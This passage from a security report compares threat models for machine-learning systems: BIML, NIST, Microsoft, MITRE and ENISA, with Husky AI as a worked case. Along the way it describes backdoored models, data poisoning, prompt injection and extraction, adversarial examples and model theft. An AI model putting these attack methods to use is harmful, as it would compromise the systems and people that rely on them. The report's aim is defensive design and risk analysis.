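Engineers can also inspect the model before installing it. Vassilev and colleagues describe tools that try to reconstruct a backdoor's trigger, but these generally assume the trigger is a fixed pattern. Another method trains a second model to recognize poisoned ones, but this requires first training thousands of example models. Researchers have also done theoretical work on backdoors that no inspection could find, although nobody knows yet whether they are practical.

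The door may be the easiest place to intervene. If the lock also requires a badge, the glasses alone won't open it, even if nobody finds the backdoor. The badge also helps against adversarial examples and ordinary model errors. A camera that saves a picture of everyone who enters would let the guards check the log.

For backdoor poisoning, NIST's 2025 edition recommends cleaning training data, inspecting models and training them more robustly. The badge differs from these measures because it changes the system around the model. But in their discussion of supply chains, Vassilev and colleagues do suggest measures like the badge, such as treating models as untrusted components and designing applications to limit the damage from a bad output.

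The component analysis also traces several attacks to a single flaw, the shared channel through which large language models receive instructions and data. An attacker can exploit it to override a developer's instructions (prompt injection), make the model reveal them (prompt extraction), or hide new instructions in a document the model will read (indirect prompt injection). NIST's index uses these names and numbers each attack separately. A reviewer using a system diagram might find the shared channel first and then see that it allows all three.

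### How many of the risks need an attacker

Many of BIML's risks don't involve an attack. McGraw and colleagues distinguished between risks that come from an attacker's deliberate actions and design flaws, which appear when "engineers with good intentions screw things up". They added that attackers can exploit those flaws too, but did not say which risks belonged to which group.

The count below is therefore this report's own, not BIML's. Entries are sorted by whether the harm BIML describes could happen if everyone involved meant well. If it couldn't, the risk needs an attacker. If it could, the entry goes in the last column, or in the middle column if BIML also describes a way for an attacker to cause or exploit the problem. The table lists all 79 printed entries by their number within each component.

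| Component | Needs an attacker | Can happen either way | No attacker described |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw data | 1, 3 | 2, 10–12 | 4–9, 13 |
| Dataset assembly | 6, 7 | 2, 8 | 1, 3–5 |
| Datasets | 1, 2, 4, 6, 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Learning algorithm | 5, 6, 11 | 1, 3, 4, 7, 9, 10 | 2, 8 |
| Evaluation | 3, 7 | 1 | 2, 4–6 |
| Inputs | 1, 2 | 3 | 4, 5 |
| Model | 2, 4, 5 | none | 1, 3 |
| Inference algorithm | 1, 3 (hyperparameters), 4 | 3 (confidence scores) | 2, 5 |
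| Outputs | 1–3 | 5, 6 | 4, 7 |
| Whole system | 7, 8 | 2, 4, 9, 10 | 1, 3, 5, 6 |
| Total | 27 | 22 | 30 |

Only 27 of the 79 entries, or 34%, need an attacker. The other 52 can do harm without one.

Several entries were hard to place:

- [eval:3:cooking the books] is in the first column because somebody is being dishonest, although that person may work for the developer.
- [model:2:Trojan] is there too, although BIML also mentions models that are "otherwise damaged", which could happen by accident.
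- [raw:1:data confidentiality], [alg:6:confidentiality] and [model:4:training set reveal] are in the first column because the main worry is that somebody will take private data. A model could also reveal a private record to a user who wasn't looking for one.
- [raw:11:time] is in the middle column. BIML mentions only attackers who delay data, but networks are often slow without any help.
- [system:4:public perception] is in the middle because its example is the chatbot Tay. The entry doesn't mention an attack, but BIML's 2019 column blamed internet trolls for one.
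- [inference:5:user risk] is in the last column because users of a remote system hand over their information voluntarily. The system's owner might still misuse it.

Other people might put some of these entries, or others, in different columns. But entries that can do harm without an attacker would still be a majority of the 52 unless at least 13 of them moved to the first column.

The count doesn't measure how serious the risks are, and it depends on how BIML divided them. For example, output that feeds back into a system counts three times in the last column, and the Trojan model counts three times in the first.

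The middle column is probably the best argument for listing attacks and accidents together, because one control can often deal with both. For [alg:10:hyperparameter sensitivity], BIML recommended testing how much a model's results change when its settings do. Engineers who do this will learn which settings an insider could change slightly to do a lot of damage. They will also learn which ones they could easily get wrong by accident, a risk that an attack taxonomy would leave out.

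### The top ten

BIML's top ten risks involve attackers much more often than those in its full list do. Applying the same question to the short descriptions in the top ten divides the risks as follows.

| Group | Risks, with BIML's rank |
|---|---|
| Needs an attacker | Adversarial examples (1), data poisoning (2), online system manipulation (3), transfer learning attack (4), data confidentiality (5), output integrity (10) |
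| Can happen either way | Data trustworthiness (6), overfitting (8) |
| No attacker described | Reproducibility (7), encoding integrity (9) |

Six of the ten need an attacker, compared with about a third of the full list, and these include all of the first five.

BIML's case for the other risks is sometimes weak. On reproducibility, McGraw and colleagues wrote that if a system can't be reproduced and nobody notices, "bad things can happen". A better reason to include it is that tampering is harder to detect when results vary between training runs. Overfitting is more clearly related to security because it makes membership inference easier. Encoding integrity covers cases like a classifier that tells cats from dogs by image resolution, which an attacker could fool by editing the metadata.

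A separate article, *The Top 10 Risks of Machine Learning Security* (2020), later covered the ten risks. In slides for a July 2023 talk, McGraw cut the list to the first five. All five require an attacker, although McGraw had argued earlier in the same slides that security risks don't always require one. Those five add little to what was already in an attack taxonomy.

### What attack taxonomies do better

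An attack taxonomy gives testers much more to work with than BIML's list does. Take adversarial examples. The attacker starts with an input $x$, whose correct label is $y$, and looks for a small change $\delta$ that makes the model's error as large as possible:

$$\max_{\|\delta\| \le r} L\big(f(x+\delta),\, y\big)$$

Here $f$ is the model, $L$ measures its error, and $r$ is the largest change the attacker may make. If the attacker wants one particular wrong answer rather than any wrong answer, the tester needs a different $L$. The attacker's capabilities determine $r$ and the number of queries. The attacker's knowledge determines how to search. An attacker who has the model's parameters can calculate which changes raise the error fastest, while one without them has to try changes and observe the answers.

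Once testers have settled these points, they can run the same attack against different defences and compare the results. Liu and colleagues did this and showed that adversarial training roughly halved their attack's success rate. Vassilev and colleagues recommend white-box attacks for such tests because they show how a defence performs in the worst case, even though few real attackers know everything about a model.

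A precisely defined attack can even make a proof possible. Differential privacy limits membership inference by adding random noise during training, so that including or leaving out any one record changes the probability of any result by at most a factor of $e^{\varepsilon}$. If half of the records the attacker tries really were in the training data, the attacker can't be right more often than

$$\frac{e^{\varepsilon}}{1+e^{\varepsilon}}$$

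With $\varepsilon = 1$, the limit is 73%. In practice, though, the guarantee can be very weak. Vassilev and colleagues note that the 2020 US census release used $\varepsilon = 19.61$, for which this formula gives almost exactly 100%.

Few of BIML's entries lead to a test like either of these. In [alg:5:blind spots], BIML warns that every learning algorithm may have blind spots, which gives an engineer nothing to measure. Other entries work well as questions for a design review. For example, an engineer can find out who can change a model's sampling temperature after the tests, and remove access from people who don't need it. But BIML's list doesn't help the engineer decide which of two defences against adversarial examples to buy.

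NIST's numbered index may make its taxonomy easier to use in formal checks. In slides about the 2025 edition, Vassilev suggested that companies could build compliance-checking products around it. BIML's labels could serve the same purpose, but someone would first have to define how a system passes each entry.

Researchers often don't use these precise definitions. Vassilev and colleagues complain that results in the field are "routinely incomparable" because papers rely on different assumptions and methods. They add that new defences often look very strong until someone tries an attack that the inventors had not expected.

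### Whether ordinary engineering faults belong in a security list

One could object that BIML's list counts almost anything that can go wrong as a security risk. A security engineer with one week to review a system would not want to spend it on a model whose training never settles [alg:8:oscillation]. If every engineering fault is a security risk, the term no longer helps a company decide what its security team should do.

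McGraw and colleagues answered this in their introduction: "No system that is unreliable and fragile can be secure." In the 2023 slides, McGraw also argued that insecure systems invite attacks, and preferred the name "machine learning security" to "adversarial machine learning" because the latter implies that an attacker is doing the hard part.

This answer is too broad. Even if every secure system has to be reliable, it doesn't follow that every cause of unreliability is a problem for security engineers. A bank vault needs solid foundations, for example, but inspecting the concrete isn't the guards' job.

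NIST's narrower boundary isn't a strong argument against BIML either. Tabassi and colleagues left out design flaws and biased data because the literature on adversarial machine learning did, which doesn't show that the literature was right to exclude them. In the same introduction, they cited NIST's general cybersecurity glossary, which defines robustness as reliable operation across a range of conditions, including attacks. In 2025, Vassilev and colleagues left open whether AI security involves important considerations that neither adversarial machine learning nor ordinary cybersecurity covers.

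A better test is whether an attacker could gain anything from a fault. The 22 entries in the middle column pass almost by definition, and some of the 30 in the last column also pass. BIML doesn't mention an attacker in [raw:9:data entanglement], but anyone who knows that a classifier detects snow can change its answer by changing the background. An attacker has little to gain from a model that never settles down during training, however, because it will probably fail its tests and never go into use.

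This test would shorten BIML's list, but it is hard to apply early in a project, when nobody knows how people will attack the finished system. That is a reason to keep the list fairly broad during design. An engineer who notices that a classifier relies on image resolution should fix that reliance even if nobody has thought of an attack yet, because the classifier will fail on ordinary photos.

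## Security principles and controls for designers

McGraw and colleagues follow their discussion of most components with a short list of controls. The second part of their report applies ten general design principles to machine learning, as Papernot had done with an older set.

BIML took its ten principles from *Building Secure Software*, a 2001 book by John Viega and McGraw. An earlier version appears in *Software security principles*, a 2000 series of articles in which McGraw and Viega hoped to prevent 90% of potential problems with ten simple rules. BIML was more cautious, warning that the list is incomplete and that the principles sometimes conflict.

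BIML traced the principles to work by Saltzer and Schroeder "from 1972", but their paper in its reference list, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, came out in 1975. According to Smith (2012), Saltzer listed five principles in 1974 while describing the security of Multics, an early multi-user computer system, and the 1975 paper expanded them to eight. Viega and McGraw's list only partly matches those eight.

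| BIML's principle | Advice to designers | Closest principle from 1975 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Secure the weakest link | Start with the part that is easiest to attack | None |
| 2. Practice defense in depth | Add another defence in case the first one fails | None |
| 3. Fail securely | Make sure a breakdown doesn't let attackers in | Fail-safe defaults |
| 4. Least privilege | Give as little access as possible, for as short a time as possible | Least privilege |
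| 5. Compartmentalize | Isolate the parts so that damage can't spread | Least common mechanism (loosely) |
| 6. Keep it simple | Prefer designs that people can understand and check | Economy of mechanism |
| 7. Promote privacy | Protect personal data and reveal little about the system | None |
| 8. Hiding secrets is hard | Don't rely on secrecy alone | Open design |
| 9. Be reluctant to trust | Limit trust in outside data, software and people | Complete mediation (loosely) |
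| 10. Use community resources | Prefer tools that many people have examined | Open design (loosely) |

Separation of privilege, a principle missing from the newer list, would have suited machine learning well. It means that an important action needs two keys, held by different people. BIML lists no control for insiders, but if two people had to approve every change to a training set or a sampling temperature, a single insider could not secretly make one.

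### Principles that change when a system learns

#### The weakest link

McGraw and Viega explained this principle with a bank and a convenience store. The bank has more money, but robbers prefer the store because its security is weaker, so an owner of both should hire guards for the store. BIML suggested thinking of data as money and asking where it comes from, where the company keeps it, and how an attacker could get counterfeit money in or real money out.

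In ordinary software, the weakest link may be outside the program too. An angry caller might talk a help desk employee into giving away a password, but the company can retrain its help desk. A company that trains a model on public web pages has no control over those pages, and somebody may have corrupted them before the project started. The company's logs won't show an attack that happened before it had a system to log, so its engineers can only check the data when it arrives.

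#### Least privilege

McGraw and Viega's example of least privilege is a mail server on Unix, which briefly needs full control of the computer to claim its network port and should then give up that control. The mail program Sendmail kept it, so anyone who found a way to trick Sendmail could take over the whole machine. BIML applied the principle to the phases of a machine learning project. An offline system no longer needs the training data once training is over, so its access to the data should end then.

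Giving up the privilege solves the problem for the mail server but only helps for a model, because the model's parameters still carry some of the data. Suppose five engineers at a hospital can read patient records during training, and 2,000 staff can query the finished model. After the engineers lose their access, the staff still have a little indirect access to the records, since membership inference can work from labels alone. Deleting a record has the same problem [raw:4:legal]. A patient may have a legal right to deletion under the GDPR, the European data protection law, but the record has already influenced the model. Retraining without it is expensive and, in BIML's view, often infeasible.

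An online system never finishes training, so there is no obvious moment to end its access at all.

#### Compartmentalization

Engineers often build machine learning systems as pipelines, in which one stage cleans the data, the next trains the model and another tests it. They may run the stages in a container, which packages a program with everything it needs and separates it from other software on the same computer. BIML warned that dividing a system into stages or using containers does not necessarily create trust boundaries. Often everything ends up in one large container with no boundaries inside it.

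If all the stages of a pipeline run in one container under the same account, a library that an attacker has tampered with in the cleaning stage can read the test set, change the learning rate and rewrite the test results, even though the pipeline diagram shows it two steps away from the tests. Engineers could create a real boundary by running the cleaning stage under its own account, whose only permission is to write cleaned data to one folder. The training stage would then check whatever is in that folder.

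McGraw and colleagues were inconsistent about how trust boundaries arise. They wrote under defence in depth that components "become natural trust boundaries", but under compartmentalization that engineers have to create trust boundaries as a separate exercise. The second statement is safer, and it applies to BIML's own diagram, which shows what each of the nine components does but not who can reach it.

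#### Keeping secrets

People can extract secrets from a program by reverse engineering it, and sometimes just by watching how it behaves. McGraw and Viega recalled that Viega and a colleague had broken a simple encryption algorithm in Netscape's email program by giving it chosen inputs. Attackers can copy a machine learning model in much the same way, using its answers to their queries, so keeping the model on a private server is not enough to protect it.

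Cryptographers dealt with this problem by publishing their algorithms and keeping only a short key secret. Smith adds that secrets should be few and easy to change. A model's owner can't follow this advice, because the valuable secret is the model's behaviour, which customers pay to see. A bank can make a stolen key useless by replacing it, but someone who steals a model still has a working copy after the owner retrains the original.

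### When the principles conflict

Defence in depth conflicts with simplicity because each layer adds to the system. McGraw and Viega's rule of thumb was that a second layer of defence is usually a good idea but a third needs careful thought. A simple calculation supports this rule. If each layer stops 90% of attacks and the layers fail independently, one layer lets through 10 attacks in 100, two let through one, and three let through 0.1. The second layer stops nine more attacks, while the third stops less than one more and may be just as much work to maintain.

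Extra layers in a machine learning system can also add risks. BIML recommended logging users' queries to catch people extracting confidential data, but warned that the log can become a big privacy risk. It also recommended filtering data, but an attacker who learns how the filter works can design input to get past it [assembly:6:filter].

The principle of simplicity was already losing influence before machine learning. Smith counted it among the 1975 principles that no longer play a central role in security, because companies sell new versions of software by adding features. BIML conceded that machine learning "seems to defy" the principle, but advised considering both how accurate an algorithm is and how well engineers understand it.

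The last two principles conflict too. In 2000, McGraw and Viega told readers to trust the community only where repeated use or public scrutiny justified it, and otherwise to be reluctant to trust. Scrutiny can fail even for ordinary software. Several security bugs in the most popular file transfer server of the time went unnoticed for more than a decade. Scrutiny is weaker still for a downloaded model, because nobody can find a backdoor by reading millions of parameters. BIML concluded that engineers can use community resources "hesitantly" if they trust the community, and should otherwise avoid them.

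### The controls and their gaps

BIML printed 26 controls. Seven are general advice for a whole component, and the other 19 address 18 particular risks.

| Component | Risks printed | Risks with their own control | General controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw data | 13 | 4 | 5 |
| Dataset assembly | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| Datasets | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Learning algorithm | 11 | 5 | 0 |
| Evaluation | 7 | 2 | 0 |
| Inputs | 5 | 2 | 0 |
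| Model | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Inference algorithm | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Outputs | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Whole system | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 79 | 18 | 7 |

More than three quarters of the risks have no specific control. Among the top ten, only online system manipulation and data confidentiality have one, although some of the general advice on data would help against poisoning. The learning algorithm has the most risks with specific controls, even though McGraw and colleagues thought it far less risky than the data.

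Useful controls include version control for datasets, which records every change and lets engineers go back to an earlier copy. Engineers can also periodically reset an online system to a known state [inference:1:online]. If they reset a spam filter every Sunday, an attacker has at most a week to retrain it. The reset also erases what the filter correctly learned that week, and it doesn't help if the saved state was already poisoned.

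Other controls restate the problem without saying how to solve it. One is "Protect your data sources if you can." Another, for data confidentiality, is to make extracting data from the model difficult. The best method BIML mentions for this is differential privacy, but it discusses that method under the privacy principle, so an engineer who reads only the lists of controls will miss it.

McGraw defended the emphasis on risks in the Dark Reading article, saying that identifying them is "more than half the battle" because it is much easier to design around a known risk. This is true of many risks on the list. For example, an engineer who realizes that the company trains new models on the same server that answers customers' queries can separate the two. But it doesn't describe adversarial examples, BIML's top risk, very well. Researchers have known about them for years, and designing around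 them has proved harder than identifying them.

### Designing around adversarial examples

Researchers usually respond to adversarial examples by trying to build a robust model, one that attackers cannot reliably fool. Raff, Benaroch and Farris argue in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* that most companies should change the system around the model instead. The paper was presented at the 2025 AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society, though Raff and colleagues had already made the argument in a 2023 preprint. They wrote that solutions from outside machine learning were apparently absent from the literature, but did not cite BIML, which in 2020 had recommended combining different kinds of sensor.

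#### What a robust model costs

Robust training can take 100 to over 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary training, and the resulting model usually makes more mistakes on ordinary inputs. Raff and colleagues compare the costs with a simple formula. Let $A$ be the ordinary model's accuracy, $z$ the accuracy lost by making it robust, and $p$ the share of inputs that are attacks. An ordinary error costs $c_n$ and a successful attack costs $c_a$. They assume that every attack fools the ordinary model, while the robust model gets attacks wrong only as often as it gets other inputs wrong. Ignoring the cost of training, the robust model is worth having if

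$$c_a\,p\,(A-z) > c_n\,(1-p)\,z$$

The left side is what it saves on attacks, and the right side is what its additional ordinary errors cost. (The paper's own simplified equation contains a misprint, but its result is correct.)

If both kinds of error cost the same, the condition becomes $z < pA$. If the standard model is 95% accurate and 1% of inputs are attacks, the robust model must be at least 94.05% accurate. A robust model that is 94.5% accurate avoids 4,500 errors per million predictions. If robust training adds $450,000 to the cost of those million predictions, each error must cost at least $100 to justify it.

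If a successful attack costs ten times as much as an ordinary error, the robust model can lose up to 8.7 percentage points of accuracy and still be worthwhile, before training costs. Raff and colleagues acknowledge that the difference in cost can be much larger. A borrower who gets a loan by mistake may pay it back, while a fraudster moves the money abroad. The formula is therefore more useful for helping a company decide whether it needs a robust model than for arguing that most companies don't.

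#### Changing the system instead

The most convincing example is a fraud against a Chinese government tax office that used face recognition to approve invoices. Criminals took photos of other people, used deepfakes to make the faces respond as if they were live, and stole $77 million. Raff and colleagues suggest that the office should have registered people in person and given each of them a cryptographic key for signing invoices, so that even a perfect deepfake would not work without the key.

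In another case, researchers played a specially designed sound while somebody spoke, which fooled a system that recognizes customers by voice. The company could defend against this by accepting calls only from phones that customers have registered. Neither change makes the model harder to fool, and both add some inconvenience for honest users.

Raff and colleagues also recommend checking a random sample of predictions by hand, which helps a company estimate $p$. If reviewers check 1,000 predictions and find no attacks, the company can be 95% confident that attacks make up less than about 0.3% of the total. This assumes the reviewers can recognize an attack.

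Raff and colleagues are less convincing on model theft. Researchers had copied a translation service for one pair of languages. Raff and colleagues reply that a thief would have to repeat the attack over 5,000 times to cover all the pairs such services support, so it would be easier to build a translation system from scratch. That is a good argument if the thief wants to compete with Google Translate, but someone who only needs German to English would have to carry out the attack only once.

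#### Where the argument stops working

Design changes help less when the attacker has the model. The antivirus company Cylance sold a detector to home users, so anyone could take it apart. People who did so found text that the detector associated with safe programs, and adding this text to malware made it look harmless. Spammers had padded their messages in much the same way. Raff and colleagues accept that robust machine learning was one of the few workable answers in this case. They also recommend considering it for governments, banks, and companies that supply models to others, because these attract determined attackers.

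Raff and colleagues rate the attacks using their own judgement. They call poisoning "unrealistic" for a typical company, while BIML ranked it second among all risks. One of their reasons is that an attacker who has to alter a lot of data would do better to spend the effort elsewhere. That reason looks weaker now that Souly and colleagues have planted backdoors with 250 documents. Their main defence is to attach a digital signature to each piece of data and its label, so that any later change can be detected. This works well for a company that labels its own photos, but it can't help if the data were already poisoned when collected, as Raff and colleagues partly concede.

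They also wrote that attackers with limited knowledge of a model succeed at most 33% of the time in realistic tests. Liu and colleagues have since done far better against commercial image services. Their results make it less safe to assume that attacks will fail, but don't affect the tax office's key, which works even if the face recognition is easy to fool.

Raff and colleagues expect the balance to change. Most attackers currently have easier options than adversarial examples, such as stealing a password or sending ransomware. As companies close off those routes, they expect the model to eventually become the weakest point, so they advise even companies that don't need robustness yet to include it in their long-term plans.

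## Other whole-system analyses, 2019 to 2022

BIML was one of several groups that reviewed whole machine learning systems around 2020. Microsoft added questions to its existing design reviews. The research organization MITRE and its partners catalogued what attackers do, and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, mapped the assets a company has to protect. These methods are easier to compare on a small system such as Husky AI.

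### Husky AI

The security researcher Johann Rehberger built Husky AI in 2020 to attack it. The system was an image classifier that detected whether a picture showed a husky. It trained on pictures found through Bing and answered queries over the web. Rehberger's threat model appears in Embrace the Red's *Threat modeling a machine learning system*.

Rehberger first drew the system in Microsoft's threat modelling tool, which automatically proposed 96 threats. He found the tool thorough but repetitive. He then went through six main assets, such as the training pictures, the stored model and the keys engineers use to log in to the server, and sorted the threats with STRIDE. The published list has 19 threats, each with its category and a note on how well the system already dealt with it.

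Rehberger did not separate ordinary threats from those that come from learning, but the descriptions make it possible to do so.

| How the attack works | Threats | Already mitigated, in Rehberger's view |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary attack on ordinary parts | 11, including stolen login keys, a tampered software library and pictures that crash the image-processing code | 5 |
| An ordinary attack on the data or the model | 6, including altered training pictures and a replaced model file | 1 |
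| An attack through learning itself | 2: searching for pictures that the model gets wrong, and uploading mislabelled pictures for it to learn from | 0 |

Seventeen of the 19 attacks use methods that would also work against a system without machine learning. One of the other two doesn't apply, because Husky AI doesn't learn from pictures that users upload. That leaves one attack specific to machine learning, in which someone keeps sending pictures until the model mistakes something else for a husky. Rehberger had no defence against this and had not yet limited the number of queries.

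The middle row describes an ordinary server intrusion that compromises the learned model. An intruder could replace the model file with a backdoored one and then deny having done it. Rehberger wasn't sure that the system kept any log that could be used to prove otherwise. He noted that people often forget about repudiation, so STRIDE was useful here.

All 19 threats involve an attacker, so none covers the failure in the best-known experiment on huskies, where a classifier learned to detect snow. Search results for "husky" probably contain plenty of snow, and BIML's [raw:9:data entanglement] would have prompted Rehberger to check for it.

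The list also has no entry for someone who publishes misleading pictures for Bing to find. Rehberger considered attackers who inject pictures in transit, and marked that threat as mitigated because the system verifies that it is connected to the right server. But this check can't confirm that a picture from that server shows a husky.

Rehberger then chose nine threats to turn into real attacks. Three were ways of finding pictures that the model misclassifies, four were attacks on the data or the model, and two were ordinary attacks. The search for misclassified pictures didn't fit STRIDE well. Rehberger classed it as spoofing in the main text, since it tricks the algorithm, but listed it under tampering in the appendix.

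### Microsoft's additions to design reviews

Microsoft published two related documents in November 2019, two months before BIML's report. In *Failure Modes in Machine Learning*, Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues (2019) listed 11 intentional failures, which an attacker causes, and six unintentional ones. They wanted developers, lawyers and policymakers to use the same vocabulary, and revised the list after trying it with Microsoft teams and 23 outside partners.

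In one unintentional failure, software agents that had learned to avoid lava in a simulated world could no longer avoid it when researchers moved it slightly. Another is incomplete testing. For example, engineers may defend a self-driving car against people who alter stop signs but forget the more likely case of wind knocking a sign down.

For each intentional failure, Siva Kumar and colleagues also recorded whether the attacker breaks a traditional access rule. They judged that in seven of the 11, the attacker doesn't. Somebody who copies a model by querying it, for example, sends the same kind of request as any other customer. Passwords and permissions alone can't stop such attacks, and it isn't clear that existing computer crime laws cover them.

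#### Questions and severity ratings

*Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies* (Marshall, Parikh and colleagues, 2019) is the companion guide for Microsoft's design reviews. Its first half consists mostly of questions for reviewers to ask, such as how engineers would know if somebody had tampered with their data, whether they could go back to an earlier version of the model, and who can contribute to the training data. Anyone whose pictures appear in Bing can contribute to Husky AI's training data, so asking the last question would have exposed the gap in Rehberger's list.

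Marshall and colleagues called data poisoning the greatest security threat in machine learning because engineers have no standard way to detect it and often train on unchecked public data. McGraw and colleagues soon reached a similar conclusion about data.

The second half of the guide describes the 11 intentional failures in more detail. Some have variants, so there are 15 entries in all. Each entry compares the attack to something security engineers already know and suggests mitigations, and all but one give a severity rating. For targeted misclassification, where the attacker gets the model to accept an input as something it isn't, the guide gives elevation of privilege as the "traditional parallel". Rehberger puts much the same attack in two other STRIDE categories, so the categories are a poor way to count or compare such attacks, though STRIDE can still help people find them.

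BIML's list has no severity ratings comparable to those of Marshall and colleagues, who rated six of their 15 threats as always critical: two kinds of misclassification, targeted poisoning, adversarial examples in the physical world, attacks on the supply chain and backdoored models. Other ratings depend on circumstances. Model theft, for example, is "important" if the model has a security function and "moderate" otherwise. Marshall and colleagues left membership inference unrated, calling it a matter for Microsoft's privacy staff, whereas BIML put data confidentiality among its top ten security risks.

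The ratings mostly depend on the kind of attack, though, and take little account of what a system does. Under a literal reading, getting Husky AI to accept a disguised cat is a critical security problem. Reviewers still have to consider what a successful attack would lead to.

The mitigations are uneven too. One is to make users wait between queries. With a ten-second wait, the 1.2 million queries that Brendel and colleagues' attack needed would take about 139 days. But the attack by Liu and colleagues needed only about 20 queries on commercial services, so the same wait would delay it by just over three minutes. For physical adversarial examples, which are always critical, the guide offers little beyond a reminder to follow traditional security practices.

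#### What happened to the accidents

The guide's list of threats omits the six unintentional failures. A few of the guide's questions would help reviewers catch accidents, such as how they would notice wrong outputs that cause no error messages. But in a third document from the same month, on how urgently staff should deal with reported problems, Marshall and colleagues stated that they covered only malicious behaviour.

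So an engineer who worked from the practical documents instead of the full list might not learn about falling stop signs. The omission is understandable, since a security response team deals with attacks, but it shows how easily a company can drop a list of accidents when fitting it into an existing security process. BIML avoided this by keeping attacks and accidents in one list, although engineers who use that list could still leave out the accidents.

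#### Shostack's review

Adam Shostack reviewed Microsoft's documents in *Threat Modeling Thursday* (2020) on the Shostack + Friends Blog. He was glad to have them and sympathized with the difficulty, but he wanted a diagram of the system under attack. In the first example in *Failure Modes*, an attacker adds noise to an X-ray so that software reads a normal scan as abnormal, supposedly without any special privileges. Shostack pointed out that the attacker would have to put the altered X-ray back into the hospital's image store, which requires write permission.

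He was right about the hospital, but somebody who sends a doctored photo to Husky AI needs no such permission. The same attack therefore breaks an access rule in one system and not in the other, so Siva Kumar and colleagues could not have given one correct answer for both. The same problem affects their example of poisoning, in which researchers altered a dataset for predicting doses of the drug warfarin. When malicious records made up 8% of the data, the dose changed by about 75% for half of the patients. Adding those records to a real hospital's database would normally require privileged access.

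Shostack was also surprised to find so little about bias. Three of the eight questions about harm to customers concerned trolls or bad publicity, which he thought reflected Microsoft's experience with the chatbot Tay. Bias might count as a "distributional shift", one of the unintentional failures, but he thought that term was a poor prompt for finding bias, because a model can learn bias from data that accurately represent the world.

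Shostack's other main complaint was about timing. Many of the questions sound like ones a security adviser would ask just before a product goes live. He suggested putting them in the future tense, so that "how would you know?" becomes "how will you know?", because a team that hasn't chosen its data yet can still act on the answer. He also wanted people to give such models names and version numbers.

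### The Adversarial ML Threat Matrix

MITRE's *Adversarial ML Threat Matrix* (2020) is for security analysts, who watch a company's systems for signs of a break-in. MITRE based it on ATT&CK, its widely used catalogue of attacks on corporate networks. Each column is a tactic, meaning a goal of the attacker, and lists techniques for achieving it. The seven tactics are reconnaissance, initial access, execution, persistence, evasion, exfiltration (taking data out) and impact.

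The matrix shows techniques specific to machine learning in orange, such as publishing a pre-trained model with a backdoor. Techniques in white, such as phishing, come from ATT&CK and also work against other systems. MITRE included both kinds because attackers use both. Microsoft, which announced the matrix in *Cyberattacks against machine learning systems are more common than you think* (2020), had also found that attackers steal a model so they can use the copy to work out how to evade the original.

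MITRE listed 12 organizations as contributors, including the two leaders. The names include McGraw and three BIML colleagues, as well as Papernot.

The project's *Case Studies Page* covers 11 incidents and experiments, including Tay and the Cylance malware detector. Another case involves the facial recognition company ClearviewAI. An attacker used a misconfiguration to get into some of its infrastructure and could have polluted its dataset, according to Dark Reading's *Microsoft & Others Catalog Threats to Machine Learning Systems*. This case would belong in the middle row of the Husky AI table because an ordinary mistake exposed a model's training data.

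MITRE acknowledged that the matrix contains only known attacks, recommends no definitive defences, and "does not provide a means to prioritize the risks". Microsoft said that the two organizations had vetted the matrix's contents as effective against systems in real use. This is a reason to take an entry seriously, but an attack that works can still be unlikely or harmless in a particular company.

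The first version was also unfinished. Several techniques have only the word "stub" as a description, and the entry on defacement repeats the description of evasion attacks word for word.

MITRE overstated some of the figures used to promote it. Microsoft reported that 25 of 28 businesses in a survey said they lacked the right tools to secure their machine learning systems. MITRE said the 25 did not know how to secure them. Microsoft also quoted a prediction by the research company Gartner that 30% of cyberattacks on AI would involve poisoning, model theft or adversarial examples. MITRE gave the figure as 30% of all cyberattacks.

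#### The door lock in the matrix

The door lock with the Trojan face recognition model shows how the matrix differs from BIML's list. In the matrix, an analyst could file the downloaded model under initial access and the stranger's glasses under evasion. BIML's list also covers the guards' trust in the lock [system:2:overconfidence] and the lock's failure to explain its decisions [output:5:transparency]. The matrix has no place for these because neither is an action by the attacker.

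The matrix is more useful after a break-in at the lock company. An analyst who finds that someone has copied the model can look along the row of tactics and consider what the attacker may do next. BIML's list is organized by component and doesn't show the sequence of an attack.

MITRE later renamed the matrix ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for Artificial-Intelligence Systems). It now has monthly releases and a filter that separates mature techniques from emerging ones, in part to help users set priorities. This partly fills the original gap, but a technique's maturity doesn't indicate how much damage an attack would do to a given company.

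### ENISA's map of assets and threats

ENISA's *AI Cybersecurity Challenges* (2020) is the broadest of these analyses. A working group of experts from companies, universities and governments helped write it, and its sources include Microsoft's guidance and BIML.

In ENISA's five-step method, analysts decide which security properties a system should have, map the system, identify the assets that need protection, identify threats to those assets, and check whether the system is vulnerable to them. ENISA mapped a generic system as a life cycle of 12 stages, from defining a business goal to assessing what the finished model did for the business. The assets fall into six categories: data, models, people and organizations, processes, tools, and "artefacts" such as access rules and design documents.

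ENISA then listed 74 threats in eight categories. Some, including natural disasters, power failures and lawsuits, would apply to almost any business, but others are more specific. In one, a group of sensors has permission to add data to a training set, and somebody makes that group a member of several other groups. Each membership may bring new permissions, so it soon becomes hard to tell what a particular sensor is allowed to do, and an untrusted sensor could end up writing to data it shouldn't have access to. An analyst using BIML's nine components would examine the dataset, but probably not the membership rules that control access to it.

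The list has a category for accidents, called "unintentional damage", but doesn't always separate them from attacks. Several threats appear both there and under "nefarious activity" with nearly the same wording. One description under unintentional damage includes the insertion of adversarial data, which is rarely accidental.

ENISA also listed the security properties that each threat could affect. Besides confidentiality, integrity and availability, it considered properties such as safety, transparency and explainability. It inferred the effects on these additional properties from the effects on the first three, and counted transparency and explainability as possibly affected whenever a threat affected any of those three. Every security threat affects at least one of the three, so transparency and explainability do not distinguish one threat from another.

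A more serious problem is that ENISA assumed in a footnote that the sources of data were already protected and secure, which contradicts its own list's inclusion of compromised data suppliers. An analysis of Husky AI that made this assumption would miss the most accessible way to poison the model. BIML's analysis starts with raw data for this reason.

ENISA left the fifth step, along with likelihood, impact and controls, to later studies of particular industries and uses. It published a follow-up, *Securing Machine Learning Algorithms*, in December 2021.

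### From failures to threats

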